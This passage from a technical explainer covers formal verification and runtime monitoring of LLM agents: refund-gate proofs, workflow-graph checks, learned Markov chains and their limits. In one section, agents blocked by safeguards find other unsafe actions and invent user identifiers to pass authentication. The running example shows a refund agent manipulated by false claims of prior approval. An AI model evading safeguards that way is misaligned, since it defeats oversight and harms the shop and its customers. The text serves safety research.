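### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents most invalid output. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and rescales the rest. Once the refund agent starts writing a tool name, for example, it can only complete one of the four valid names. The method resembles top-k sampling, except that a grammar determines which tokens remain. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) names two tools, Guidance and Outlines, that turn a grammar or a schema into such a filter.

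The filter guarantees that a call is well formed but not that it makes sense, and it can make a bad call more likely. Suppose the model gives a probability of 98% to starting an ordinary sentence, 1.5% to escalating and 0.5% to issuing a refund. If the grammar allows only tool calls, the filter removes the first option, and the probability of a refund rises to 25%. A developer can avoid this by including "reply to the customer" among the permitted actions. The symbol for invalid output is still necessary, because the model may reach its length limit in the middle of a call.

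### Abstract states

Naming the actions leaves fewer options at each step, but ten steps with four tool names still allow 1,048,576 sequences. To reduce this number, the engineer also has to merge states. An abstraction function α maps each detailed state of the agent, including its context, memory and environment, to one of a finite set of abstract states. Two conversations that differ in every word can map to the same abstract state.

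The abstract model has an arrow for action u from s to s′ if at least one detailed state behind s can move to at least one detailed state behind s′ by that action:

s →ᵘ s′ if there are c and c′ with α(c) = s, α(c′) = s′ and c →ᵘ c′

Koohestani and colleagues build their abstract model this way and also label each arrow with the observation the agent received. The model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every real run and possibly some impossible ones.

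A safety proof on such a model also applies to the real agent. Replacing each state in a real run c₀, c₁, …, cₙ with its abstract state gives a matching path in the abstract model. Every step on this path has an arrow, because the corresponding real step is the example that the definition requires. If a real run broke the rule, its matching path would break it too, provided that α keeps the facts the rule mentions. So if the checker finds no path that breaks the rule, no real run breaks it either.

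There are too many detailed states to list, so in practice the engineer adds an arrow wherever she can't rule out a step. She does this because a missing arrow can hide a real violation, while an unnecessary one can cause a false alarm but never a false proof.

### The refund agent in four states

The refund agent must not issue a refund before an eligibility check has succeeded. Two yes/no flags are enough to verify this for a single order: whether a check has succeeded, and whether the agent has issued a refund. If neither is true, the state is "unchecked". If only the check has succeeded, it is "eligible", and if both are true, it is "refunded". A refund without a successful check leads to a violation state, which the model never leaves.

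The language model may pick any tool at any time, and the eligibility check may return any result. This gives 24 arrows:

| State | Look up | Check: yes | Check: no or time-out | Refund | Escalate | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Unchecked | Eligible | Unchecked | **Violation** | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Refunded | Eligible | Eligible |
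| Refunded | Refunded | Refunded | Refunded | Refunded | Refunded | Refunded |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

These four states replace the million sequences of tool names and cover runs of any length. There are fewer states than sequences because different histories can lead to the same state. An agent that looks up the order and gets a yes is in the state "eligible", and so is one that gets a time-out, escalates, tries again and then gets a yes. A checker therefore explores "eligible" only once, whereas in the tree of texts it would have to explore what follows each history separately.

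The checker finds a violation after one step, when the agent issues a refund without first checking eligibility. The same mistake occurs in 523,776 of the roughly one million ten-step sequences, almost exactly half.

This counterexample can occur with any model that samples without truncation, but the table doesn't show how likely it is. If all choices are left open, the probability of a violation ranges from 0 in the best case to 1 in the worst. Narrowing that range requires probabilities estimated from recorded runs.

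### Adding a gate

The shop can also change the program by adding a gate, which is ordinary code between the model and the payment tool. The gate stores the result of the eligibility check and blocks every refund until that result is "yes". This changes one entry in the table, so a refund attempt in the state "unchecked" now leads back to "unchecked".

The agent starts in "unchecked", one of the three states other than the violation state. All 18 arrows from those three states now lead to one of the three, so the agent can't reach the violation state in any number of steps. The worst-case probability of a violation therefore falls from 1 to 0.

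This proof is about the gate, so it holds for any language model behind it. Because the table lets the model try every tool in every state, the proof covers an untrained model, a newer one that the provider swaps in, and one that a fraudster has manipulated with a message. Koohestani and colleagues recommend separating what the model selects from what the program permits, because this works even when nobody can explain the model's choices.

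The proof holds only if every refund passes through the gate and the gate gets a correct answer directly from the eligibility service. An agent that can also run shell commands might pay the customer by another route, and a model that could set the eligibility flag by writing "the customer is eligible" could open the gate itself.

The result also covers only the rule as the engineer wrote it. An agent that gets a yes, checks again, gets a no and then issues a refund still obeys the rule, because the rule requires only one successful check. The rule also allows the agent to refund the same order twice. The flags hold enough information for a rule against second refunds, and a checker given that rule would report the path "check, refund, refund", which the gate doesn't block.

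### When the gate says no

A gate that refuses refunds doesn't help customers get them, so an agent could satisfy the proof by escalating every case. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguards blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another, and some invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding rests on a single study.

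Some of this loss may be avoidable if the constraint applies while the model is still writing. Agent-C, another system in their survey, translates temporal rules into logical formulas and uses constrained decoding to exclude any tool call that would break them, so the model writes a permitted call instead of receiving a refusal. In its developers' tests, GPT-5's conformance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance rose from 77.4% to 100%. These tests covered closed domains, where someone could write the relevant rules in advance.

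### False counterexamples and exact abstractions

The real agent may be unable to carry out a counterexample found on the abstract model. Suppose the shop has installed the gate, but the engineer leaves the eligibility flag out of her model. All situations before a refund then share one abstract state. The gate would allow a refund in some of them, so, by the definition of the arrows, the model allows one in all of them. The checker reports that the agent can begin with a refund, although the real gate would block it. The engineer can remove this false alarm by splitting the state again, but this makes the model larger.

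Koohestani and colleagues give a condition that excludes such alarms. An abstraction is exact for control if any two detailed states c and c′ with α(c) = α(c′) allow the same abstract transitions after the same observation. The model without the eligibility flag fails this test, because the gate allows a refund in one of the merged states and blocks it in another. The model with both flags passes, because the gate's decision depends only on them.

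Under an exact abstraction, the agent's program permits every path of the abstract model, but whether the agent can follow each one also depends on the language model. Koohestani and colleagues assume that the language model gives every permitted transition a positive probability. That is reasonable for sampling without truncation but may fail for greedy decoding or top-k sampling. A safety proof needs neither an exact abstraction nor this assumption, since an over-approximation is enough.

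### How much the agent can remember

Two flags are a very small memory. Koohestani and colleagues ask what happens when an agent can store more, and sort agents by the memory that persists from one step to the next. They treat a trajectory as a sequence of pairs, each consisting of an observation and an action from finite alphabets, and describe the set of all sequences the agent can produce:

| Memory between steps | Set of possible sequences | Example | Can a program always decide whether the agent can reach an unsafe state? |
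|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Regular | A booking form with a fixed list of fields | Yes |
| An unlimited stack | Context-free | A manager that delegates nested subtasks | Yes |
| Unlimited storage that the agent can reread freely | Recursively enumerable | An agent that keeps its own files and notes | No |

A set of sequences is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise its members by reading them from left to right. If an agent has a fixed amount of memory, its abstract states form such a machine. The refund agent's possible action sequences therefore form a regular set, as do those of a booking agent that stores only a destination, a date, a budget and a confirmation, each with a limited number of values.

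A stack is a pile from which the agent can take only the top item. It suits delegation. The agent puts "plan the trip" on the stack, then "check the calendar" on top, and returns to planning when it has finished with the calendar. The stack can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states. Reachability is still decidable because the next step depends only on the current control state and the top item. An algorithm can therefore work out what each subtask can do without listing every possible stack beneath it. Other questions become undecidable, such as whether two such agents can produce exactly the same sequences.

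Once the agent can reread unlimited storage in any order, it can carry out any computation. The set of its possible sequences is then recursively enumerable, which means that a program can list them. Every possible sequence will eventually appear in the list, but the program may run forever without confirming that a given sequence is impossible.

Reachability is undecidable for such agents because of the halting problem. An agent could use its notes to simulate a program step by step and issue a refund when the program stops. A checker that could always determine whether such an agent ever issues a refund could also determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

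The paper only sketches the proofs, but the three correspondences closely follow textbook results about automata. Developers can use them to see which design choices make checking harder. Koohestani and colleagues advise choosing the weakest type of memory that suffices for the task. The same software framework can produce any of the three types, depending on what the developer lets the agent store. Several agents that each have a fixed amount of memory still have a fixed amount together, although their numbers of states multiply. If they share an unlimited file that all of them can reread, the whole system belongs in the undecidable group.

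The undecidability theorem rules out an algorithm that answers the question for every agent of this type, but a proof about a particular agent may still be possible. Real storage is finite, and a developer can limit the number of steps, tokens or files, which makes the problem decidable, though it may be enormous. An abstraction can also ignore the storage. If the refund agent kept unlimited notes, nobody could predict in general what it would do, but the proof about the gate would still hold because the table allows any action regardless of the notes.

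### The prompt as hidden memory

Koohestani and colleagues identify the prompt as the main weak point in their framework. A developer may believe that an agent stores only four fields of a booking form, when its program also sends the whole conversation to the language model at every step. The conversation is then a second memory, and anything in it can affect what the model does next.

The refund gate checks only its flags, so the prompt doesn't affect which refunds it permits, but it does affect how likely the agent is to choose each permitted action. Two customers whose orders are both "eligible" may have very different chances of a refund because one of them was rude three messages earlier. A Markov chain with a single probability for the transition from "eligible" to a refund would be wrong for both customers.

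Koohestani and colleagues also warn that the abstract model may be unsound if it omits a variable that affects which actions are possible or what arguments they take. Their classification covers only the agent's own memory and sets no limit on what its tools can compute. The behaviour of tools and users can also change, which makes any measured probability out of date.

### Checking workflow graphs

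Many developers draw a workflow graph that fixes which step can follow which, so the model chooses only where the graph branches. Agentproof, which Xavier and colleagues built, extracts this graph from software written with the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate formal description of the workflow by hand, which takes about 60 lines for an eight-node workflow in the language of the established checker SPIN.

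Six of Agentproof's checks concern the shape of the graph. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the dead end and the path that leads to it, while testing would find the error only if someone tried an ordinary email.

Another check tests whether a human always approves a sensitive action. The program deletes every node where a human steps in, then searches again for a path to the sensitive tool. Any path it finds lacks human approval, and if it finds none, every path to the tool goes through a human.

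Agentproof can also check temporal rules. It turns each rule into a small automaton, usually with two or three states, and searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states, there are at most |V| · |Q| pairs. The search follows every branch, including those the real agent would never take, so it is an over-approximation. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

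The researchers tested the program on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had a structural defect, and ten had no human step. These figures don't measure how common such defects are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes. They also concede that some of the ten may not need a human. No temporal check required more than 24 pairs. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds for 5,000 nodes, so computing time is hardly a concern at this level of abstraction.

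Making sure that the graph and the rules are right is harder. In LangGraph programs, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It therefore wrongly classifies a step called "manager_approval" as a language-model step, and would presumably count one called "humanize_reply" as human approval.

One of the 15 temporal rules in the test, labeled "deploy approval", requires an approval between each deployment and the next. A workflow that deploys software first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies this rule. So does one that deploys once and never asks, because only a second deployment would violate it. Even a flawless search may therefore pass a workflow that the rule's author wanted to forbid.

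Agentproof also couldn't fully verify the refund rule, because its graph search represents a tool step by the tool's name, without the result. It could show at most that every path to a refund includes an eligibility check, not that the check returned a yes. If the model can choose any tool at any time, the graph connects every tool to every other, and the search reports a possible refund without a check even if a gate in the code would block it.

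Dantas and colleagues consider the main limitation of such methods to be the need for a finite graph fixed in advance, because they believe most deployed agents plan as they go. The case studies by Pan and colleagues suggest this is less true of business agents, which mostly followed a fixed sequence of tasks.

### Treating the model as an oracle

The refund table treats the language model as an oracle, a component that may return any answer at any time. One preprint surveyed by Dantas and colleagues applies this idea to a complete agent. It places the oracle inside a finite-state machine and states temporal rules for memory, tool calls, calls to add-on skills and human approval. This avoids analyzing the neural network, but someone still has to decide which events the state machine records. If the agent can write to its memory without the machine recording it, the rules for memory don't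 cover that write. Dantas and colleagues rate the preprint at high risk of bias, a grade they give to early-stage work with thin evaluations or unquantified claims. The preprint is therefore better evidence for the design than for how well it works.

In another approach from the survey, a language model translates a plan into a formal model, which a checker then examines. In judging whether plans followed their specifications, this method with GPT-5 had an F1 score of 96.3% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). However, nobody verified that the formal models had the right meaning, so there is no reason to think that they are over-approximations, and a proof about them may not hold for the plan.

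According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, while a long coding task may involve hundreds. The refund agent shows that a long run isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the rule or the abstraction has to distinguish many different histories.

### Asking the model once per state

An oracle covers every language model, so it can't be used to tell a good one from a bad one. Gross and colleagues instead check one particular language model. The user supplies a Markov decision process that describes the environment, and their tool queries the language model for an action in each state the agent can reach. The tool follows only the chosen action, adds the states that can result, and repeats this until there are no new states. This produces a Markov chain, which the model checker Storm analyzes exactly.

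They tested five small open-weight models on three simple tasks. In one of them, an agent crosses a frozen lake of four by four squares, with holes in four of them. It moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the other tasks, a taxi has to avoid running out of fuel, and a trader has to avoid bankruptcy. The table shows some of the results:

| Failure | Model | States | Time | Probability |
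|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling into the water | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 15,276 s | 0.98 |
| Falling into the water | Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 13 s | 0.97 |
| Falling into the water | Mistral 7B | 4 | 0.5 s | 0 |
| Running out of fuel | Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 13 s | 1 |
| Running out of fuel | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 6 | 34 s | 0 |
| Going bankrupt | Llama 3.2 3B | 691 | 678 s | 0.15 |
| Going bankrupt | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | – | over 5 hours | – |

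For comparison, a small network that had learned each task by trial and error fell into the water with a probability of 0.18 and never ran out of fuel or went bankrupt. Generating the language models' answers took nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the lake to produce a one-word answer.

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Given where the holes are, the only way to stay out of the water while visiting just four squares is to answer "up" every time. An agent that does this slides back and forth along the top edge forever and never reaches the goal in the opposite corner. DeepSeek-R1's success with the taxi also needs a caveat, because two of its answers were invalid and the parser may have replaced them with a default action.

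The method avoids hidden memory by describing only the current state in the prompt, so the agent's history can't influence its answer. For the refund agent, the prompt would contain just the two flags, and three questions would be enough to check it. But the prompt then couldn't include the customer's message, which is the input most likely to make a real agent break the rule.

The result also applies only to one wording of the prompt and one random seed. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed so that the model gives one answer per state. They could not replace that single answer with a probability for each action because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, didn't give them access to next-token probabilities.

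## Learning a transition model from recorded runs

The four-state table for the refund agent without a gate shows that a violation is possible, but its probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1. An engineer can narrow this range by recording runs and counting how often the agent moves from each abstract state to each of the others. The counts give a Markov chain, from which a model checker can calculate how likely a violation is. This is an estimate, so unlike an over-approximation, it can't prove that a violation never happens.

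### From recorded runs to a chain

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, written with Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, build such chains to warn of unsafe behaviour before it occurs. In their main example, a household agent is cooking dinner when the user asks it to fetch a package from the porch. It must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The procedure has five steps:

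1. An expert chooses n predicates, which are yes/no questions about the situation. Here there are three: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes.
2. A program answers these questions at every moment of every recorded run, which turns each moment into a list of n truth values. For example, (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on and the agent left less than ten minutes ago. Each such list is an abstract state, so there are at most 2ⁿ states.
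3. The program counts nᵢⱼ, the number of times the runs go from state i to state j, and nᵢ, the total number of steps taken from state i.
4. It turns the counts into probabilities. To do so, it adds a small constant α to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, a method called Laplace smoothing:

   P(sⱼ | sᵢ) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢ · α)

Here kᵢ is the number of possible transitions from state i, and Wang and Wei set α to 1. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one.

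Three predicates allow eight states. The engineer can drop the two in which the agent is in the kitchen and has also been away for ten minutes, and only one of the other six is unsafe.

In the stove chain, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. If these are raw counts and the state has four possible transitions, smoothing by adding one to each transition's count changes this to 32/188, or 17.0%. A possible transition that never occurred in the recordings gets 1/188, or 0.5%. Without smoothing it would get zero, and a rare accident would be impossible in the chain. But in a state with only three recorded steps, an unseen transition gets 1/7, or 14%, and this estimate depends more on the added counts than on the agent's recorded behavior.

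A simplified chain with invented numbers shows the last step. Suppose an agent at the lit stove finishes cooking with probability 0.7 and leaves the kitchen with probability 0.3. Once it has left, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. The probabilities of a violation, x at the stove and y away from it, satisfy

x = 0.3y and y = 0.2 + 0.8x

so x is about 0.08 and y about 0.26. The probability of staying safe therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.74 when the agent leaves the kitchen, although it has not yet broken the rule.

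If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With so few states, the calculation took only 430 milliseconds on average, and looking up stored results took less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

### How many runs a guarantee needs

A chain learned from a handful of runs may differ a lot from the agent's real behaviour. Wang and Wei adapt an existing theorem that limits this error. Let P(φ) be the true probability that a run satisfies a property φ, and P̂(φ) the probability calculated from the learned chain. The theorem gives a number of observations after which

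|P̂(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. So ε is the largest error the engineer will accept, and δ is the risk that an unlucky set of recordings produces a larger one. With |S| states and δ′ = δ/|S|, she can stop recording once every state i satisfies

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (maxⱼ |1/2 − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − 2ε/3)²]

Halving ε makes the required number about four times larger. The expression in square brackets depends on the observed proportions and lies between 0.06 and 0.25 when ε is 0.1. B is the conditioning number, which measures how much small errors in individual transition probabilities can change the probability that the property holds.

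This guarantee covers all properties that one can state in the temporal logic CTL. A weaker one covers only the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It needs neither B nor smoothing, so fewer runs are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the requirements are as follows:

| Setting | What the guarantee covers | Runs needed | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | All CTL properties | 530 to 10⁵ | 30 per task |
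| Driving | Reaching an unsafe state | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

Wang and Wei state this gap themselves. They chose a small number of runs to find out whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data, and they don't claim that the guarantee holds for the chains they tested.

The formula gives the lowest figure, 185, for a single proportion in the worst case (200 × ln 40 × 1/4 ≈ 184.4). With only 30 runs, the same calculation gives an ε of about 0.25. If the predicted safety is 0.86, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.61 to 1, so it is hard to tell whether it falls below a threshold of 0.9.

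The highest figure, 10⁵ runs, may be too low. Wang and Wei report values of B between 1 and 481 for the household chains. With B = 481, the formula requires at least 13 million visits to each state, so 10⁵ runs would be enough only if each run visited every state about 130 times.

### States that the agent rarely leaves

Household tasks progress through steps such as picking up an object, opening a cupboard and putting the object away, but a car may stay in the same abstract state for a long time. In the driving tests, the program recorded a state every tenth of a second. More than 99.9% of steps stayed in the same state, and the probability of moving to any other state was below 10⁻⁵.

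This makes the chain extremely sensitive to small errors. Suppose that at each step, a car in a certain state has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing, an equal chance of getting out of danger, and otherwise stays in that state. The probability that it eventually crashes is 0.5. If the engineer underestimates the chance of crashing at each step by 1 in 100,000, she concludes that a crash from this state is impossible.

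Smoothing doesn't solve the problem. If 10,000 recorded steps in this state contain no exit, smoothing gives both exits a probability of 1/10,003. Since the two are equal, the chain predicts a crash with probability 0.5, even if only one exit in a thousand would actually be a crash.

Wang and Wei measured conditioning numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸ for the driving chains. Even at 10⁷, the formula requires more than 5 × 10¹⁵ visits to each state, which would take about 18 million years of driving per state at ten steps per second.

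They therefore used raw frequencies for driving and relied on the weaker guarantee. The resulting chain assigns zero probability to any transition missing from the recordings. This is a concern with 30 runs, because an event that occurs in 2% of runs has a 55% chance of not occurring in any of them.

### How well the predictions worked

In the household tests, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini carried out simulated tasks from a safety benchmark at temperature zero. The table shows the results for different thresholds. The last column is the remainder, assuming no run counts as both unsafe and completed.

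| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten.

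Stopping tests the chain more directly than warning does, because the effect of a warning also depends on how the language model responds. At θ = 0.3, stopping cut unsafe runs by 28% and completed runs by 18%. At θ = 0.5, the figures were 47% and 31%. The predictions therefore identified unsafe runs better than chance, but many of the runs the monitor stopped would probably have ended well.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. They also rate seven of the field's nine main claims as having very low certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

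The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The method works on Apollo because it needs only a record of the system's states, however the system chooses its actions. One rule checked in the tests is that a car approaching a stop line at a yellow light must stop within ten seconds. To check it, Wang and Wei added a countdown of 100 steps to the state, which turns each original state into as many as 103 states.

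The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. They also tested it on safe drives from six scenarios to measure false alarms:

| θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At θ = 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the warning time of 38.66 seconds is no evidence that it could recognize danger. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. In one of those three, it came 0.01 seconds before, but the calculation alone takes about 0.1 seconds.

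### The Markov assumption

A learned chain assumes that the agent's next step depends only on the current abstract state, but facts that this state leaves out may still affect what the agent does.

The stove chain has this problem. Its state "stove on, agent away for less than ten minutes" doesn't record how long the agent has been away, so the chain gives the same probability of breaking the rule after one minute as after nine. A countdown like the one in the driving tests would separate these cases, but it would also add many states.

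The refund agent can illustrate how large the error may become. Suppose it has looked up an order but not checked eligibility. If the customer has simply asked for a refund, the agent goes on to break the rule 2% of the time. If the customer has claimed that a colleague already approved the refund, it does so 40% of the time. None of the predicates records this claim, so both situations share one abstract state. The violation rate the engineer measures depends on how common each situation is:

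| | Simple request | Claimed approval | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the recordings | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% |
| In later use | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21% |

The learned chain predicts 5.8%, but once customers discover that the claim works, the real rate is 21%. Recording more runs with the original mix of customers would only bring the estimate closer to 5.8%. As Wang and Wei acknowledge, the sample-size guarantee limits the error from having too few runs, but not the error from an inadequate abstraction, which is the problem here.

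Even if the mix stays the same, a monitor with θ = 0.9 would never intervene in this state, because a 5.8% risk is below its 10% limit. It would therefore miss every conversation where the risk is 40%.

The chain can also get the average wrong over several steps. Suppose a customer asks for three refunds in one conversation, and the claim of approval affects either all of them or none. With the original mix, the chain predicts at least one violation in 1 − 0.942³, or 16.4%, of conversations. This time it overestimates the risk, which is actually 13.1%, because the violations are concentrated in a few conversations.

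An engineer who suspects the cause can separate the two situations by adding a predicate for the claim. TriCEGAR, a related system, uses decision trees to find predicates in recorded runs. But each new predicate can double the number of states, and the estimates for all of them must come from the same recordings.

### Testing the assumption on the recordings

Engineers can partly test whether recorded runs fit a Markov chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that does this. The program represents each step by features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry, groups similar steps into states, and fits a chain in which every run ends in success or failure.

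Their example is a company whose refund agent succeeded in 72% of its tests. The company may now want to know how that figure would change if the agent could take more steps. The chain gives the probability of success within d steps as

R(d) = e · (I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵈ⁻¹) · r

where e marks the starting state, I is the identity matrix, Q contains the transition probabilities between unfinished states, and r contains each state's probability of succeeding at the next step. For an agent with a single unfinished state that succeeds with probability 0.1 per step and fails with probability 0.05, R(5) is 0.37, and R(d) approaches 0.67 as d grows.

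Before anyone relies on such an answer, the program runs two tests. One compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one. It calculates

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how well the first-order and second-order chains fit the recordings (their log-likelihoods), and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. The ordinary chain passes if Δ is positive, which means that the better fit of the second-order chain doesn't justify its additional parameters. The other test compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the recordings.

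Tran-Truong and Le tried both tests on artificial runs. The comparison of the two chains detected the longer memory in all 15 sets of runs from second-order chains, but the test of success times detected it in none. All 30 sets from ordinary first-order chains passed both tests. In another experiment, they fitted chains to half of the runs from seven simulated agents. The chains' predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the result on the other half by at most 5.3 percentage points.

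The researchers generated all of these runs from chains they had built themselves, so, as they point out, the runs do not prove that real agents behave like Markov chains. They have not yet applied the program to recordings from established agent benchmarks, because that requires stable definitions of each step's features.

The comparison with a second-order chain is also less informative when there are few recordings. With eight unfinished states and two outcomes, an ordinary chain has 8 × 9 = 72 free parameters and a second-order chain has 64 × 9 = 576. The log-likelihood would have to rise by more than 504 for the test to reject the ordinary chain. Thirty runs of ten steps are very unlikely to produce that large a rise, so the ordinary chain would pass even if the agent had a longer memory.

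The tests might also miss the customer's claim in the refund example. If the agent passes through the same abstract states in both situations before it reaches the shared one, the recordings look exactly like those of an agent with a constant 5.8% risk, so a test that uses only the abstract states can't detect the difference, however many runs are recorded.

### Learning while the agent runs

Wang and Wei learn their chains before deployment and don't update them afterwards. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent works, so that the model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a line of code that reports each transition. A background process updates the observed frequencies and regularly passes the model to the checker Storm. If a probability crosses a limit, the system can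 alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

In the refund example, such a model would adjust to the new mix of customers, but slowly if it weights all past runs equally. After 1,000 visits to the shared state with the old mix and 1,000 with the new one, it would estimate a violation rate of 13.4%, while the current rate is 21%. It would also still assign every customer the same average risk.

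The system learns a Markov decision process in which the choices left open are the agent's actions. Koohestani illustrates it with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The checker can then calculate the highest possible probability of a successful repair, or the lowest expected number of steps. A very high number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

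These best-case figures can overstate how often an agent will succeed. Suppose searching the code leads to a repair with probability 0.2, and looking for similar calls leads to one with probability 0.6. An agent that searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time succeeds with probability 0.3. The best-case figure is 0.6, which the agent would reach only by always looking for similar calls. To predict what the agent will do, the engineer has to include how often it makes each choice, which turns the model back into a Markov chain.

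Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept and doesn't measure how accurate its predictions are. He notes that runtime monitoring can't prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and repeatedly checking the whole model could take too much computation for complex agents.

### Letting a language model choose the categories

In *ATLAS* (2026), Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues use a language model to define the abstraction. They test this on an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers, a standard exercise in security testing. The agent writes shell commands and reads their output, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance.

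The language model first reads the recorded runs and proposes categories for the commands and their results. It then merges categories with similar meanings and assigns every step in every run one command category and one result category, such as "check privileges" and "found something exploitable".

An algorithm called Alergia then builds the chain. It arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, in which runs share a branch as long as their labels agree. Next, it merges nodes that are followed by similar behaviour and calculates the transition probabilities. Two steps with the same label can remain separate states if the agent tends to behave differently after them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that their method can therefore recover relevant history that a single step's labels don't show, whereas AgentGuard and TraceToChain need abstract observations that already satisfy the Markov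 assumption.

In the refund example, Alergia could separate the two kinds of customer if an earlier label recorded the claim of approval and there were enough runs. In 20 runs with the original mix, about two would contain the claim, and there is a 36% chance that the agent would obey the rule in both. The algorithm would then have no basis for keeping the two situations apart. If the language model left the claim out of its categories, even a large number of runs might not help.

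The experiments covered 12 vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each and at most 20 steps per run. On one computer, a faulty setting let the agent run any command as administrator. After discovering this, the agent used the setting immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring first, which is the kind of habit that is hard to see in a single recording.

Two of the learned chains had 41 and 57 states. Twenty runs provide at most 400 steps, so the larger chain averaged at most about seven observations per state. The overall pattern may still be right, but many of the individual probabilities must be very uncertain.

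Lopez-Miguel and colleagues evaluated the chains by using them to guide smaller language models. In the most successful version, a program tracks the smaller model's current state in the chain and suggests one action at a time. Each model made five attempts on each computer:

| Model | Successes without help | Successes with step-by-step suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 3 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
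| Ministral 14B | 1 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

The chains therefore contain useful information about how the original agent succeeded. The form of the advice also mattered, since the 8B model succeeded only once in 60 attempts when it received a description of the most common successful path all at once. A safety estimate would require the chains to predict the agent's behaviour with the right probabilities, which none of these results measure. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to apply probabilistic model checking to the chains.

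## What action names leave out, and the cost of putting it back

Both the gate proof and the learned chains describe a run by the names of its actions. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund have the same name, "send message" covers both an apology and a lie, and "run command" covers anything a computer can do. If a rule depends on one of these differences, an engineer has to add that difference to the model, and each addition can multiply the number of states.

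### Arguments

In the four-state model of the refund agent, the program filled in the amount. If the shop lets the language model choose it, the proof that every refund follows a successful eligibility check still holds, because that rule doesn't depend on amounts. But the engineer can't state a rule that refunds above 100 dollars need a manager's approval, because the abstraction leaves out the amount.

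A threshold is easy to restore. She splits "refund" into "refund up to 100" and "refund above 100" and adds a yes/no flag for the approval, which at most doubles the number of states.

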